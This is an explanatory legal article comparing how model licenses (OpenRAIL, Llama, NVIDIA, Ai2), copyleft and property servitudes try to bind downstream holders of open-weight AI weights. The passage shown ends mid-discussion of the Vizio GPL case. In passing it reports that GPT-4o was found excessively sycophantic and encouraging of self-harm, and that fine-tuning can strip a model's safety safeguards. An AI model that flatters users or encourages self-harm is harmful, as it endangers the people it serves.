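# Attaching safety obligations to model weights: licenses, copyleft, servitudes and easements

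## What it means for an obligation to follow the weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code that runs them, make up the model. Many developers publish them under a license with a use restriction, which forbids certain uses such as surveillance or weapons work, and a pass-on clause, which requires anyone who republishes the model to impose the same terms on the next recipient. These terms are meant to keep safety obligations attached to the model as copies spread. Lawyers have tried to do the same with software and, above all, with land, with mixed success.

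### Weights and their copies

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes weights as arrays of numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Training starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs. Running the model also requires separate software to do the arithmetic. But Henderson and Lemley point out that anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that software without much trouble, so having the weights is, for practical purposes, enough to have the model.

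Model weights are stored in files, and a copy contains exactly the same numbers as the original, so it does the same work when run on the same software. A developer who lets a million people download a model still has the model. The older law on obligations that follow an asset developed mostly around things that pass from one holder to the next, such as a field that a farmer sells, whereas weights mostly spread by copying.

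A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and answers customers' requests from there has little need for obligations that follow the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what such a company can do: monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the company can do none of these things to that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found excessive sycophancy and encouragement of self-harm in its answers, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A developer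 can stop offering a model, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, determined people can still get it from anyone who has rehosted it or kept a local copy.

A model's built-in safeguards are also fragile. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing three percent of a model's weights stripped out its safety guardrails. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that fine-tuning (further training on new data) can erode safeguards even when the data are harmless and the person doing it means no harm. They add, however, that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that deliberate misuse of them is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. This reduces the number of people likely to misuse these models but gives the developer no control over them.

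### Why a promise stays with the person who made it

Suppose a developer publicly promises to test its model for dangerous abilities and to refuse weapons work. Someone who downloads the weights does not take on those promises, much as the buyer of a used car does not take on the seller's resolution to drive slowly.

A contract generally binds only its parties, who have a direct legal relationship that lawyers call privity. *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a US appeals court, concerned telephone listings sold on CD-ROM with a license that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the discs, ignored the license and resold the listings online. The court enforced the license against him because the software had shown the terms on his screen and he had gone ahead. But the judges also observed that the license would not affect someone who found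 a copy on the street. Copyright would still limit the finder's freedom to copy the search program on the discs, because it is a right against everyone. The finder was a hypothetical example, so the remark is not a ruling, but it states the ordinary rule, and many people who come across model weights are in something like the finder's position.

Even when a third party knows about a contract, the people it protects have limited remedies against that third party. D'Onfro (2024), in *Contract-Wrapped Property*, imagines the owners of heirloom rosebushes who sell some to a florist on the understanding that the florist will not sell the roses in the owners' home state. The florist sells there anyway, to a wedding planner who knows about the agreement. The owners can sue the florist, but contract law gives them no claim against the planner. Tort law might, if they can show that the planner knew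 of the contract and intentionally caused the breach, but then they would probably get money, when they want the sales to stop.

Some obligations bind people who were not party to the original agreement. A tenant whose landlord sells the building, for example, usually keeps the lease, although the new landlord never promised the tenant anything. Hansmann and Kraakman (2001), in *Property, Contract, and Verifiability*, treat this as the mark of a property right, which its owner can enforce against both the person who granted it and anyone who later acquires the asset. The burden then runs with the asset, meaning that it binds each later holder whether or not that holder agreed.

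Contracts can partly imitate an obligation that follows an asset to each new owner. Hansmann and Kraakman describe an artist who wants no future owner to alter a painting. The artist can make the first buyer promise not to alter it and to resell it only to people who make the same promise to the artist. They think this arrangement is awkward but workable, especially with a notice on the back of the canvas, the cooperation of galleries, and a heavy agreed penalty for breach, such as half the resale price. They regard the difference between such a chain of contracts and a true property right as one of degree.

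A pass-on clause creates the same kind of chain for model weights, but this chain is harder to maintain. A painting has one owner at a time, so its chain is a single line, and a gallery may be monitoring it. A popular model's chain branches at every download, and if one person carelessly or dishonestly passes the model on without the clause, every later copy from that branch is free of the obligation. A penalty of half the resale price also doesn't deter someone who gives the model away.

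### One model, five parties

Developer A releases a model under a license that prohibits using it for weapons work, requires users to keep its safeguards in place, and requires them to pass these terms on. B accepts the license, fine-tunes the model and republishes the result with A's license attached. B's version is a derivative model, meaning a model made from another one. C downloads B's version and uploads it elsewhere under a permissive license, which allows nearly everything. D downloads it from C without knowing about A's terms. Later, E buys A's business.

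| Party | What that party agreed to |
|---|---|
| A | None of the restrictions; A wrote them for other people |
| B | All three terms, in a contract with A |
| C | A's terms, if downloading from B counted as acceptance; C could at least have read them |
| D | C's permissive license and nothing else |
| E | The contract by which E bought the business |

C is a realistic case. Henderson and Lemley write that researchers regularly re-upload models and derivatives under different licenses, even when they should not. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for corporate clients by the law firm Cooley, advises companies that get weights through an intermediary to look into their licensing history to the extent possible. If D is a careful company, it might trace the model back to A, but a student who sees a permissive license on C's page has no obvious reason to try.

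So A has a clear contract claim against B if B breaks the terms, an arguable one against C, and none against D. Tortious interference, which might have applied to the wedding planner, does not apply to D either, because D did not know there was a contract.

The license restricts the people who receive permission but leaves A, which grants it, as free as before (see A's row in the table). A could release the model and sign a weapons contract the next day without breaching the license, although a separate promise or a law might forbid it. When E buys A's business, the license therefore doesn't restrict E either. E may well acquire A's right to sue B, but it may choose not to use that right, or may release the next version with no restrictions.

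The example contains two problems that need different solutions. B, C and D are downstream recipients, each with a copy of the weights that came from A or from an earlier recipient. They are hard to reach because they are numerous, scattered and often anonymous, and a promise by A that binds A's buyers does not bind D. E is a successor-owner, which has acquired the developer's own rights. E is easy to reach because it is one identifiable buyer with lawyers and a written agreement, but A may not have been under any obligation that the sale could carry across. Even a well-drafted pass-on clause does not solve that problem.

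### Duties to refrain and duties to act

The ban on weapons work is a negative duty. D has never heard of it but will probably comply with it for years, having no interest in weapons. Testing a model, reporting incidents and maintaining safeguards are affirmative duties, which a person has to know about and have the money and skill to perform.

The law is warier of attaching affirmative duties to assets than of attaching restrictions. D'Onfro notes that many countries let landowners place lasting restrictions on what later owners may do, but only a few, notably the United States and Israel, widely let them require later owners to perform specific acts. Most legal systems confine such obligations to leases and to basic matters between neighbors, such as the upkeep of a shared wall. The caution makes sense for weights too, because requiring every downloader to run a testing program is more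 demanding than requiring them to stay away from weapons.

A's second term, to keep the safeguards in place, is only partly negative. If it means "do not remove them on purpose", B can comply by leaving them alone. But Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so B may destroy them without meaning to and would find out only by testing. Flaws discovered after release raise the same difficulty. A can publish a corrected version, but it helps only where downstream developers adopt it, and a term requiring them to do so would impose an affirmative duty. A developer who wants safeguards to last after others start modifying the model therefore mostly needs affirmative duties, the kind that courts and legislatures are slowest to attach to an asset.

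### What a running obligation needs

Whatever the asset, an obligation that is to bind later holders needs five parts.

1. A right to attach to. Somebody must own a legal right in the asset that the obligation can limit, such as title to a field or copyright in a program. Otherwise there is only a promise, and a promise stops at the parties. Whether weights carry any such right is in serious doubt.

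2. A means of passing on. Either the law moves the obligation along with the asset, as with the lease, or each holder has to impose it on the next. A's license relied on the holders, and it failed at C.

3. Notice. Hansmann and Kraakman put this at the center of property law. The person who keeps a right in an asset needs to be sure that the latest buyer knew of it, the buyer needs to check what the seller said, and a judge needs to be able to verify both. An unscrupulous seller can take the notice off the back of a painting, and C can leave out A's license file just as easily. Klerman and Bechtold, in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, who argue that restrictions on goods should be able to bind later buyers, would supply notice through existing registries and new technologies, with registration and renewal fees to discourage restrictions of little value. A registry of models would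 help D only if D could match a fine-tuned, renamed copy to the right entry.

4. An enforcer. Someone must have the legal standing to act, the will to do it, and some way of learning about the breach. A may have the will but, as Tse and colleagues observe, a developer that has released its weights can no longer see what people do with them. After the sale the decision to sue may be E's.

5. A remedy. A court has to be able to order something worth having. Money is a poor fit, because A gave the model away and would struggle to show a loss, and because payment after a weapon exists comes too late. An order to stop would serve A better. It would bind D and leave everyone else who downloaded from C untouched.

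Four legal devices try to supply these parts.

A use-restricted model license permits use of the weights on stated terms and relies on a pass-on clause to carry those terms from one recipient to the next. It is the only one of the four that developers designed for AI models.

Copyleft is a copyright license that lets people share and change a work if they pass on the same freedoms. Programmers devised it for software. It is enforceable because someone who copies the work without complying may infringe the copyright, even without a contract.

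An equitable servitude is a restriction on property that courts enforce against later owners who had notice of it. The doctrine developed for land from an 1848 English decision, and courts have mostly refused to extend it to goods.

A conservation easement is a restriction on the use of land that the owner grants, under a statute, to a charity or public body. That body, called the holder, can enforce the restriction against every later owner and remains the holder when the land is sold.

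## How use-restricted model licenses pass their terms to the next recipient

Use-restricted licenses pass a developer's terms from one recipient, B, to the next, C, in two main ways. B must either write the restrictions into its own agreement with C or give C the developer's license, which C accepts by using the model. The OpenRAIL licenses rely mainly on the first method, and Meta's Llama licenses rely mainly on the second. NVIDIA and the research institute Ai2 have also tried to require recipients to take certain actions, such as replacing a safeguard they remove or reporting what a modified model is for.

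### OpenRAIL

RAIL stands for Responsible AI License. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* says that a license with this name must forbid certain uses and require everyone downstream to keep at least the same prohibitions. "Open" means the developer charges nothing and lets recipients relicense the model, or their own versions of it, on any terms that keep those prohibitions. An "M" at the end means the restrictions cover the model.

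The research collaboration BigScience wrote the first license of this kind for its language model BLOOM, then adapted it into a general version, the Open RAIL-M License (BigScience, 2022). An attachment to the general version lists thirteen banned uses. It bans exploiting minors, defamation and harassment, impersonation without consent, harmful falsehoods, and personal information that could be used to hurt someone. It also bans discrimination on protected characteristics, harm to people because of their behavior or personality, and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. The remaining bans cover breaking any applicable law, publishing machine-generated content without disclosing its origin, fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, medical advice, and uses in justice, policing, immigration or asylum such as predicting who will commit a crime.

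The list does not mention weapons or forbid removing a model's safeguards. A, the developer in the earlier example, wanted terms covering both and would have to add them.

CreativeML OpenRAIL-M is a variant for image generators such as Stable Diffusion. According to the RAIL Initiative, it differs mainly in its preamble and in omitting two of the thirteen restrictions, those on undisclosed machine-generated content and on impersonation. Omitting the impersonation restriction is surprising in a license for image generators, since BigScience's own example of impersonation was deepfakes.

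BigScience defined derivatives broadly to include fine-tuned models and any other model created by transferring patterns from the original's weights, internal activity or outputs so that the new model performs similarly. The definition explicitly covers distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, and training on synthetic data generated by the original. A distilled model may contain none of the original's weights. The parties to a contract can still agree to call it a derivative, but the licensor can't hold someone who never agreed to that definition to it unless the law also treats the model as a derivative.

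Clause 4(a) requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the use restrictions, as an enforceable provision, in any legal agreement governing its use or distribution, and to notify later users that the restrictions apply. B must also give recipients a copy of the license, mark the files it changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. Offering the model through a website or programming interface counts as distribution, so B must meet these terms even if its modified weights stay on its own servers.

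The RAIL Initiative gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model into a commercial chatbot. The company can sell its version under an ordinary commercial license if that license includes the original model's use restrictions. The Initiative compares this to copyleft. The comparison is fair for the duty to pass terms on, but the terms passed on under OpenRAIL are prohibitions rather than the freedoms that copyleft preserves.

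It is less clear who could enforce the restrictions against C. The BigScience license requires B to include them "as an enforceable provision by You", where "You" is B. This might mean only that B must include them, or that B must be able to enforce them. On either reading, the agreement is between B and C, and B may not want to sue its own customers. A would do better to show that C also took a license directly from A. The copy of the license that C receives supports this, because it is addressed to anyone who uses the model. But the license also allows B to sublicense, so C's permission may come from B. The GPL, the best-known copyleft license, avoids the problem with a sentence that gives each recipient a license directly from the original author, but OpenRAIL has no equivalent.

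Clause 7 lets the licensor restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that violates the license, and update the model electronically, but these rights are useful mainly for copies the licensor still hosts. The clause also requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. BigScience intended this duty for critical failures, according to the RAIL Initiative, but some users feared having to pay for every update, even a worse one. A later template, OpenRAIL++-M, drops the duty, which was the only term in the earlier license that might have brought a safety fix to people already running the model.

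BigScience also made the copyright license irrevocable and included no general clause ending it on breach. If B breaks the rules, A therefore has to argue that the license never covered what B did, because BigScience granted it "subject to the terms and conditions".

### Llama

A person accepts Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) by clicking a button or by using or distributing any part of the model. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) lists the banned uses, and the agreement incorporates it by reference, making it part of the contract.

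This policy contains both of A's terms. It forbids military uses and weapons development, along with malware, fraud, the operation of critical infrastructure and many other uses. It also forbids intentionally circumventing or removing "usage restrictions or other safety measures", so B doesn't breach this term if harmless fine-tuning unintentionally weakens the safeguards. B must also tell end users about any known dangers of its system, but has no duty to look for dangers.

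When B distributes Llama 4, a derivative, or a product containing either, B must provide a copy of Meta's agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". B must also include a short notice file naming the license in any copies of Meta's own materials. Unlike OpenRAIL, Meta's agreement does not require B to write the restrictions into its own terms. Meta relies on C to accept the agreement by using the model. B also promises not to "allow others to use" Llama 4 for banned purposes, which might make B responsible for C's use if B knew what C was doing and could have stopped it.

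Under Meta's method, everyone gets the same text, no intermediary can weaken it by paraphrasing it, and Meta has a direct claim against each person who accepts. But the method works only if C sees the agreement, and the agreement gives a web address for the banned uses instead of listing them. The policy at that address refers readers to its most recent copy online, which leaves some doubt about whether a user must follow the list as it stood on the day of the download or as Meta later revises it.

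Meta treats distillation differently than BigScience does. If B trains another model on Llama 4's outputs and distributes it, the new model's name must begin with "Llama". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of a developer who generates a synthetic dataset with Llama and trains a new model on it. Meta requires only the name, not the "Built with Llama" label, because the new model may not contain Llama at all. The duty to supply the agreement covers Llama, its derivatives and products containing them, so on Meta's reading a model trained only on outputs can reach C without the use policy, whereas under OpenRAIL the restrictions would go with it.

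The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses barred people from using outputs to train other models, but Meta relaxed this rule in Llama 3.1. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2024) marked up the changes from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. One change was to the duty to supply the agreement, which had applied to products that "use" Llama and now applies to products that "contain" it. A company whose app sends questions to a Llama model on someone else's servers plainly uses Llama, but it can argue that its app does not contain Llama.

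Section 2 of the agreement requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out to ask Meta for a separate license. Someone who receives Llama as part of an integrated end-user product is exempt only from that section, so a hospital that buys software with Llama built in is still subject to the use policy, at least as Meta wrote the agreement.

The use policy ends with a restriction on multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text. Meta grants no license for these models to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. End users of products that incorporate the models are exempt. According to Meta's FAQ, a company based outside the EU can have its EU staff work on the models and can sell the resulting products in Europe, but its EU-based affiliates may not take part in the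 development.

Meta withholds permission from the excluded companies rather than asking them to promise anything, which is a different legal technique from banning a use. A firm in Lyon that downloads the weights anyway has no license to breach, so Meta would probably need copyright, or some other right in the weights, to stop it.

Meta may terminate the agreement for any breach, and the user must then delete the "Llama Materials" and stop using them. The agreement lists derivative works separately from those materials, so B could argue that it may keep its fine-tuned version. The agreement also doesn't explain what happens to C when B loses its license. C's permission should survive if it comes directly from Meta, but this is an inference from the agreement's structure.

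### Licenses that require recipients to act

The OpenRAIL and Llama licenses mostly prohibit particular uses. NVIDIA went further in its Open Model License, which it is now replacing. The conditions of use in the June 2024 version did not mention safeguards (NVIDIA, 2024). By April 2025 NVIDIA had added a sentence that automatically ended all rights under the license for anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model. That October NVIDIA softened the rule, so that the rights end only if the person does this without a "substantially similar" guardrail appropriate to their use (NVIDIA, 2025).

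The exception is sensible because a company building a tool for malware analysts may need to remove a filter that blocks all discussion of malware, and can limit access to the tool instead. But NVIDIA's clause also covers unintentional reductions in a guardrail's efficacy. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause these, so B might lose its license as soon as it finishes training, without knowing it. To be safe, B would have to test the guardrails before and after training, then decide whether any replacement was similar enough. It is also unclear whether "guardrail" includes a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, or only separate filters and settings.

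The agreement also does little to pass the duty on to later recipients. NVIDIA required anyone distributing the original model to include the agreement, but did not clearly require this for a derivative, and it let B license a derivative on different terms. Although the agreement purports to bind anyone who uses a derivative, C would have a good defense if nobody had shown it the agreement.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, bases the terms of its ImpACT licenses on the risk level of the model or dataset. According to Ai2's summary, recipients of a low-risk model or dataset can share both the original and their own derivatives. At medium risk they can share only derivatives. At high risk they can share nothing outside their own organization, so the high-risk license hardly needs a clause passing its terms to the next recipient.

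Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) shares much of OpenRAIL's structure. Its definition of a model derivative covers distillation and synthetic data in nearly the same words as OpenRAIL's, and recipients must include the use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own agreements. The restrictions include military weapons, nuclear weapons technology and military surveillance. Recipients also promise not to circumvent the license's requirements or help others do so.

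Unusually, B must file a Derivative Impact Report before releasing a derivative, telling Ai2 what the derivative is for. Ai2 may publish what B reports. To encourage candor, Ai2 ends the license of anyone who sues another person over what that person disclosed in a report. The form takes a few minutes, and Ai2 acknowledges that it relies on people's honesty. The duty is modest because B does not have to test anything, but it would give the developer a list of who has modified the model and why, which most licenses do not provide.

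The reporting duty probably stops at B. Ai2 requires B to pass on the use restrictions and supply a copy of the license, but does not require B to make C file reports. The license applies to people who use material that Ai2 licenses, and C is using B's version. So if C modifies the model again, Ai2 may never hear about it.

Ai2 also paid more attention to remedies than the others did. It gives a violator thirty days' notice to fix the breach and can then terminate the license. If the violator breached a use restriction, Ai2 may name them publicly, and they must delete the original and stop using any offending derivatives. Users agree in advance that a forbidden use would cause Ai2 irreparable harm and that Ai2 may seek a court order to stop them. Ai2 then doesn't have to put a price on its loss, though a judge may still disagree about the harm.

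### What B and C would owe

B kept A's license on its fine-tuned version, and C replaced that license with a permissive one. Whether either violated the license depends on which one A chose.

| | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Meta Llama 4 | NVIDIA, October 2025 | Ai2 low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the original's outputs | A derivative if it imitates the original | Name must begin with "Llama" | No general rule | A derivative if it imitates the original |
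| What B must do for C | Put the restrictions in B's own agreement; give notice and a copy of the license | Supply Meta's agreement; label and name the model | No clear duty for a derivative | Put the restrictions in B's own agreement; supply a copy of the license |
| Duty on B to act | Reasonable efforts to use the latest version | Disclose known dangers to end users | Replace weakened guardrails | Report the derivative's intended use |
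| Consequence of breach | No general termination clause | Meta may terminate; B must delete | Automatic loss of rights over guardrails | Termination after thirty days' notice; possible public naming |

Under OpenRAIL, B has complied but C has not, provided that C accepted the license, because C left out the restrictions. This is almost exactly the first enforcement case the RAIL Initiative describes. The Initiative advises the developer to write to the uploader first, since the omission may be a mistake, and then to ask the platform to take the model down. A takedown removes C's page, but D keeps its copy. The Initiative treats going to court as the exception. Anyone else who notices the omission can report it too, which gives A some unpaid help with monitoring.

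With Llama, C is again in breach if it accepted Meta's agreement, this time for not passing the agreement on with the model. The terms are harder to enforce against D. They treat use of the model as acceptance, but D, unlike the buyer in *ProCD*, never saw them and saw only C's permissive license. The naming rule may help here. If the name of B's model starts with "Llama" and C keeps it, D has at least a hint that someone else's terms may apply, though C can rename the file.

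Under NVIDIA's license, C's upload might not breach anything. B was free to choose different terms for its derivative, and if B had chosen permissive ones, C would have repeated them. Under Ai2's license, C should have kept the use restrictions, but Ai2 receives a report only from B.

### Are the terms clear enough to follow?

In *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"* (July 2023), the lawyer Kate Downing objected that these licenses are vague. For example, BigScience bans medical advice even when a doctor checks the model's answers, while Meta bans only the unauthorized or unlicensed practice of a profession. BigScience also forbids any use that has the effect of harming people on the basis of their predicted personality. A company that screens job applicants could break that rule unintentionally and might find out only after the harm had happened.

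In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Kyle Mitchell (2023) wondered how much the drafters wanted to pursue unethical users and how much they wanted to express concern. The RAIL Initiative's guidance gives some support to the view that they wanted to express concern, because it describes a license as the developer's statement of how it would like people to use the model. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since a scrupulous company may well follow such a statement. But vague terms burden scrupulous companies most, because their lawyers will read the terms broadly and people planning fraud will ignore them.

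Meta explains its terms in an FAQ, which gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's grid. According to the FAQ, the policy forbids this, but a registered infrastructure operator may still use Llama for unrelated work. Meta also invites people with prohibited or doubtful uses to ask for a decision on their case. This guidance helps careful users, but the FAQ is not part of the contract. Ai2 instead wrote a narrower restriction than BigScience's ban. It allows fully automated decisions if the user does the necessary diligence and installs safeguards that follow industry best practice, but it leaves users to work out what best practice is.

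*Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, by McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, argues that developers should use common clauses. If many developers used the same words, lawyers would have to interpret them only once, and someone combining two models would not have to reconcile two lists of restrictions. But standard wording would not make a vague clause precise, and it is in tension with the RAIL Initiative's view that developers should choose restrictions to suit what their model can do.

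### Are the licenses open?

The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source software, which rules out restrictions on fields of use. It accused Meta of "open washing" in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, and one reply on its forum pointed to Llama 4's exclusion of Europeans as further proof. The RAIL Initiative accepts that its licenses fail the definition but still calls them open, because people can reuse, modify and sell the models for any use the license doesn't prohibit. Once a model carries use restrictions, nobody downstream can release a derivative under a true open source license. Sonar, a software company, warns businesses that restrictions on one component can affect everything they build on top of it.

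The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, has a more fundamental objection. Its April 2026 statement, as summarized in wxie's *RAIL* (2026), holds that any license denying users their freedom is nonfree and unethical. According to the longer extracts in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, RAIL licenses do not require developers to release the training data, settings and source code that people would need to control their own computing, and the restrictions do not stop a developer from using the license to exercise power over users. The Foundation would prefer strong copyleft, with the copyrights held by organizations that have the resources to enforce it. It has a point about resources, since OpenRAIL mostly leaves enforcement to whoever released the model.

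The case for RAIL depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have released the model permissively, the restrictions take something away from users. But in an essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis argues that before OpenRAIL, a developer worried about misuse had almost no option except to close off access. This is a good argument where the developer really would have kept the model private, because a restricted release then gives the public more than it would have had. It is weaker where the release was already planned and the license merely made it look more responsible.

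Several developers have moved toward more permissive terms. Ai2 took its training dataset Dolma off the ImpACT license because researchers were using the data in unexpected ways and needed more flexibility (*Making a switch*, 2024). It also told people who had put ImpACT terms on their own derivatives that they could keep those terms or change them. If they kept them, anyone who received the derivative might remain bound by restrictions that Ai2 itself had dropped.

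The permissive agreement that NVIDIA (2026) released in April has no guardrail clause and makes the license irrevocable except against people who bring certain copyright or patent suits. In May the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use the foundation's own permissive license, OpenMDW-1.1, for future models in four families. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) came out under that license in August. Two days later Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted OpenMDW-1.1 to the Open Source Initiative on the Linux Foundation's behalf. Meta has also used a permissive license for at least one model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a new open-weight model under Apache 2.0, a standard open source license with no list of banned uses. Older releases do not automatically move to the new licenses. Llama 4 came out under its own agreement, and NVIDIA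 still lists its robotics family, Isaac GR00T, under the Open Model License.

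## How copyleft binds recipients who never signed anything

A's license did not bind D because C broke the chain of contracts. Copyleft avoids this problem because it relies on copyright, not on an agreement with each recipient. One copyleft license, version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2), covers the core of the Linux operating system.

### Permission on conditions

Copyright law forbids copying, adapting or distributing someone else's program without permission. The GPL grants everyone that permission, on conditions. Under GPLv2, a company may distribute a program in the form that computers run, "provided that" it also supplies the source code (the version that programmers write and edit) or a written offer to supply it. If the company does neither, it has no permission to distribute those copies, and doing so infringes copyright.

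If the author sues, the company may reply that it never signed anything. That could be a complete defense to a contract claim, but it doesn't help against a copyright claim, because only the license allowed the company to distribute the program. Under the terms of GPLv2, nobody has to accept the license, but nothing else grants permission to modify or distribute the work. A company that denies accepting the license is therefore conceding that it copied the program without permission.

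Under the GPL, each recipient gets a license directly from the program's author. When B redistributes A's program to C, C gets the files from B but permission from A. If several people wrote the program, each recipient gets a license from all of them, according to a complaint, quoted by Mitchell (2021), in a lawsuit against the television maker Vizio.

Suppose A had published a program under the GPL instead of a model under A's own license. B modifies the program and republishes it properly. C then deletes the license file and posts the program under permissive terms. C has infringed A's copyright, and C's permissive license gives D no rights in A's code, because C had no right to license that code on terms other than the GPL. D may still run the program. On the usual reading, D may also redistribute it under the GPL, since A's license extends to D despite C's misconduct. But if D builds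 the code into a closed product and sells it, D infringes too, even if D honestly believed C, because copyright infringement does not require knowledge. A court may still consider D's innocence when it sets damages.

This is hard on D, who may not learn of the GPL until A's lawyer writes, but it also lets copyleft work when an intermediary is dishonest. The method requires A to own a copyright, which is routine for program code but doubtful for model weights.

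GPLv2 automatically ends the rights of anyone who copies or distributes the program in violation of its terms. People who received copies from the violator keep their own licenses as long as they comply, a point that readers of Meta's Llama agreement have to infer. GPLv2 has no grace period, so a company can lose its right to distribute the program through one careless shipment. GPLv3 is more lenient. A violator who stops regains its rights provisionally, and permanently if the copyright owner sends no notice within sixty days. A first-time violator can also keep its rights by fixing the problem within thirty days of a notice.

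### Which broken terms count as infringement

The GPL's method works only if violating the license is copyright infringement, not just a breach of contract. Lawyers call a term that limits the permission a condition, and any other term a covenant. Violating a condition can be infringement, but violating a covenant supports only a contract claim. The difference matters a great deal to someone who gave the software away and has little financial loss to claim.

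*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) established that open source terms can be conditions. Robert Jacobsen led a project that wrote free software for controlling model trains and released it under the Artistic License. He accused Matthew Katzer's company of distributing some of it without the required description of how the files differed from the originals. The trial court treated the license terms as covenants, but the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, reversed. As the Orange County Superior Court recounts in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2023), the appeals judges relied on the license's description of its terms as conditions and on the words "provided that", which usually create a condition under California law. They also accepted that the terms served a purpose, including an economic one, although nobody paid for the software.

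GPLv2 also uses the words "provided that", so its source code requirement looks like a condition as well. But a later case makes it much less promising for a model developer to rely on that wording alone, as in "provided that you do not use the model for weapons work".

*MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010) concerned Glider, a bot sold by MDY that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard, the game's publisher, forbade players to use bots. It argued that players who used Glider exceeded their license and infringed the game's copyright, and that MDY helped them do so. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed. It held that breaking a license term is infringement only if the breach involves one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to reproduce, adapt or distribute the work. Using Glider broke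 Blizzard's rules but did not copy or alter the game.

The judges compared two of Blizzard's other rules. A player would infringe copyright by making an unauthorized adaptation of the game, but would only break a contract by spoiling the game for others. Without this limit, they reasoned, a software company could turn any behavior it disliked into copyright infringement by forbidding it in a license condition. *Jacobsen* is consistent with this rule because the breach there was distributing modified files.

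A ban on weapons work looks much more like the bot rule than the source code rule. Copyright includes no exclusive right to decide what people use a work for. The developer's best reply is that running a model copies its weights into the computer's memory, so a license could permit that copying only for approved purposes. But World of Warcraft players also loaded the game into memory when they used Glider, and Blizzard still lost its copyright infringement claim. A better-drafted license might help a little, since the court also found that Blizzard had not clearly made its permission depend on the bot rule, but it would not remove the judges' worry about companies turning behavior they dislike into infringement. The judges did suggest that failure to pay might be a special case, but that would not help a developer that gives its model away.

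A's three terms fare differently under *MDY*, even assuming that copyright protects the weights.

| A's term | How someone breaks it | Exclusive right involved | A's likely claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons work | Runs the model for that purpose | None, apart from the copy in memory | Contract |
| Keep the safeguards | Removes them by fine-tuning | Adaptation | Infringement, if the term is a condition |
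| Keep the safeguards | Evades them with a clever prompt | None, apart from the copy in memory | Contract |
| Pass the terms on | Republishes the model without them | Distribution and reproduction | Infringement, if the term is a condition |

A would therefore have a stronger copyright claim against C, who left out some paperwork, than against a company that obtained the model properly and used it to design a weapon. A safety license should do the opposite. A clause that ends the license upon misuse would help somewhat, because any copy the user made afterward would lack permission and A could sue over it. But A would still have to find out about the misuse, and the misuse that ended the license may already have caused the harm.

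### A customer sues Vizio

Only a copyright owner, or someone to whom the owner has given exclusive rights, can sue for infringement. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a New York charity that defends copyleft, has spent five years trying to establish that a customer can enforce the GPL too, through contract law.

The Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found software on it under GPLv2, as the law firm Baker Botts recounts in *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026). It asked for the source code. Vizio tried six times to supply it and failed each time, according to the trade publication PPC Land. In October 2021 the Conservancy sued in Orange County, California. In *Current Status of Vizio Case*, the Conservancy explains that it asked for no money, only for an order requiring Vizio to hand over the complete source code.

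It argued that the GPL is a contract between the programmers and Vizio, and that people who buy the televisions are third-party beneficiaries, meaning outsiders who may enforce a contract because the parties meant to benefit them. This was new, since copyright owners had brought the earlier US cases over GPLv2, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The closest thing to an exception was *Versata v. Ameriprise*, in which a software customer raised the GPL in a counterclaim after its supplier sued it.

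Vizio first tried to move the case to federal court. It argued that US copyright law preempted the Conservancy's claim, meaning that federal law displaced conflicting state law. If the claim was really a copyright claim, state contract law could not support it, and a customer who owned no copyright could not bring it. A federal judge disagreed in 2022 and sent the case back to Orange County, where Vizio made the same argument.

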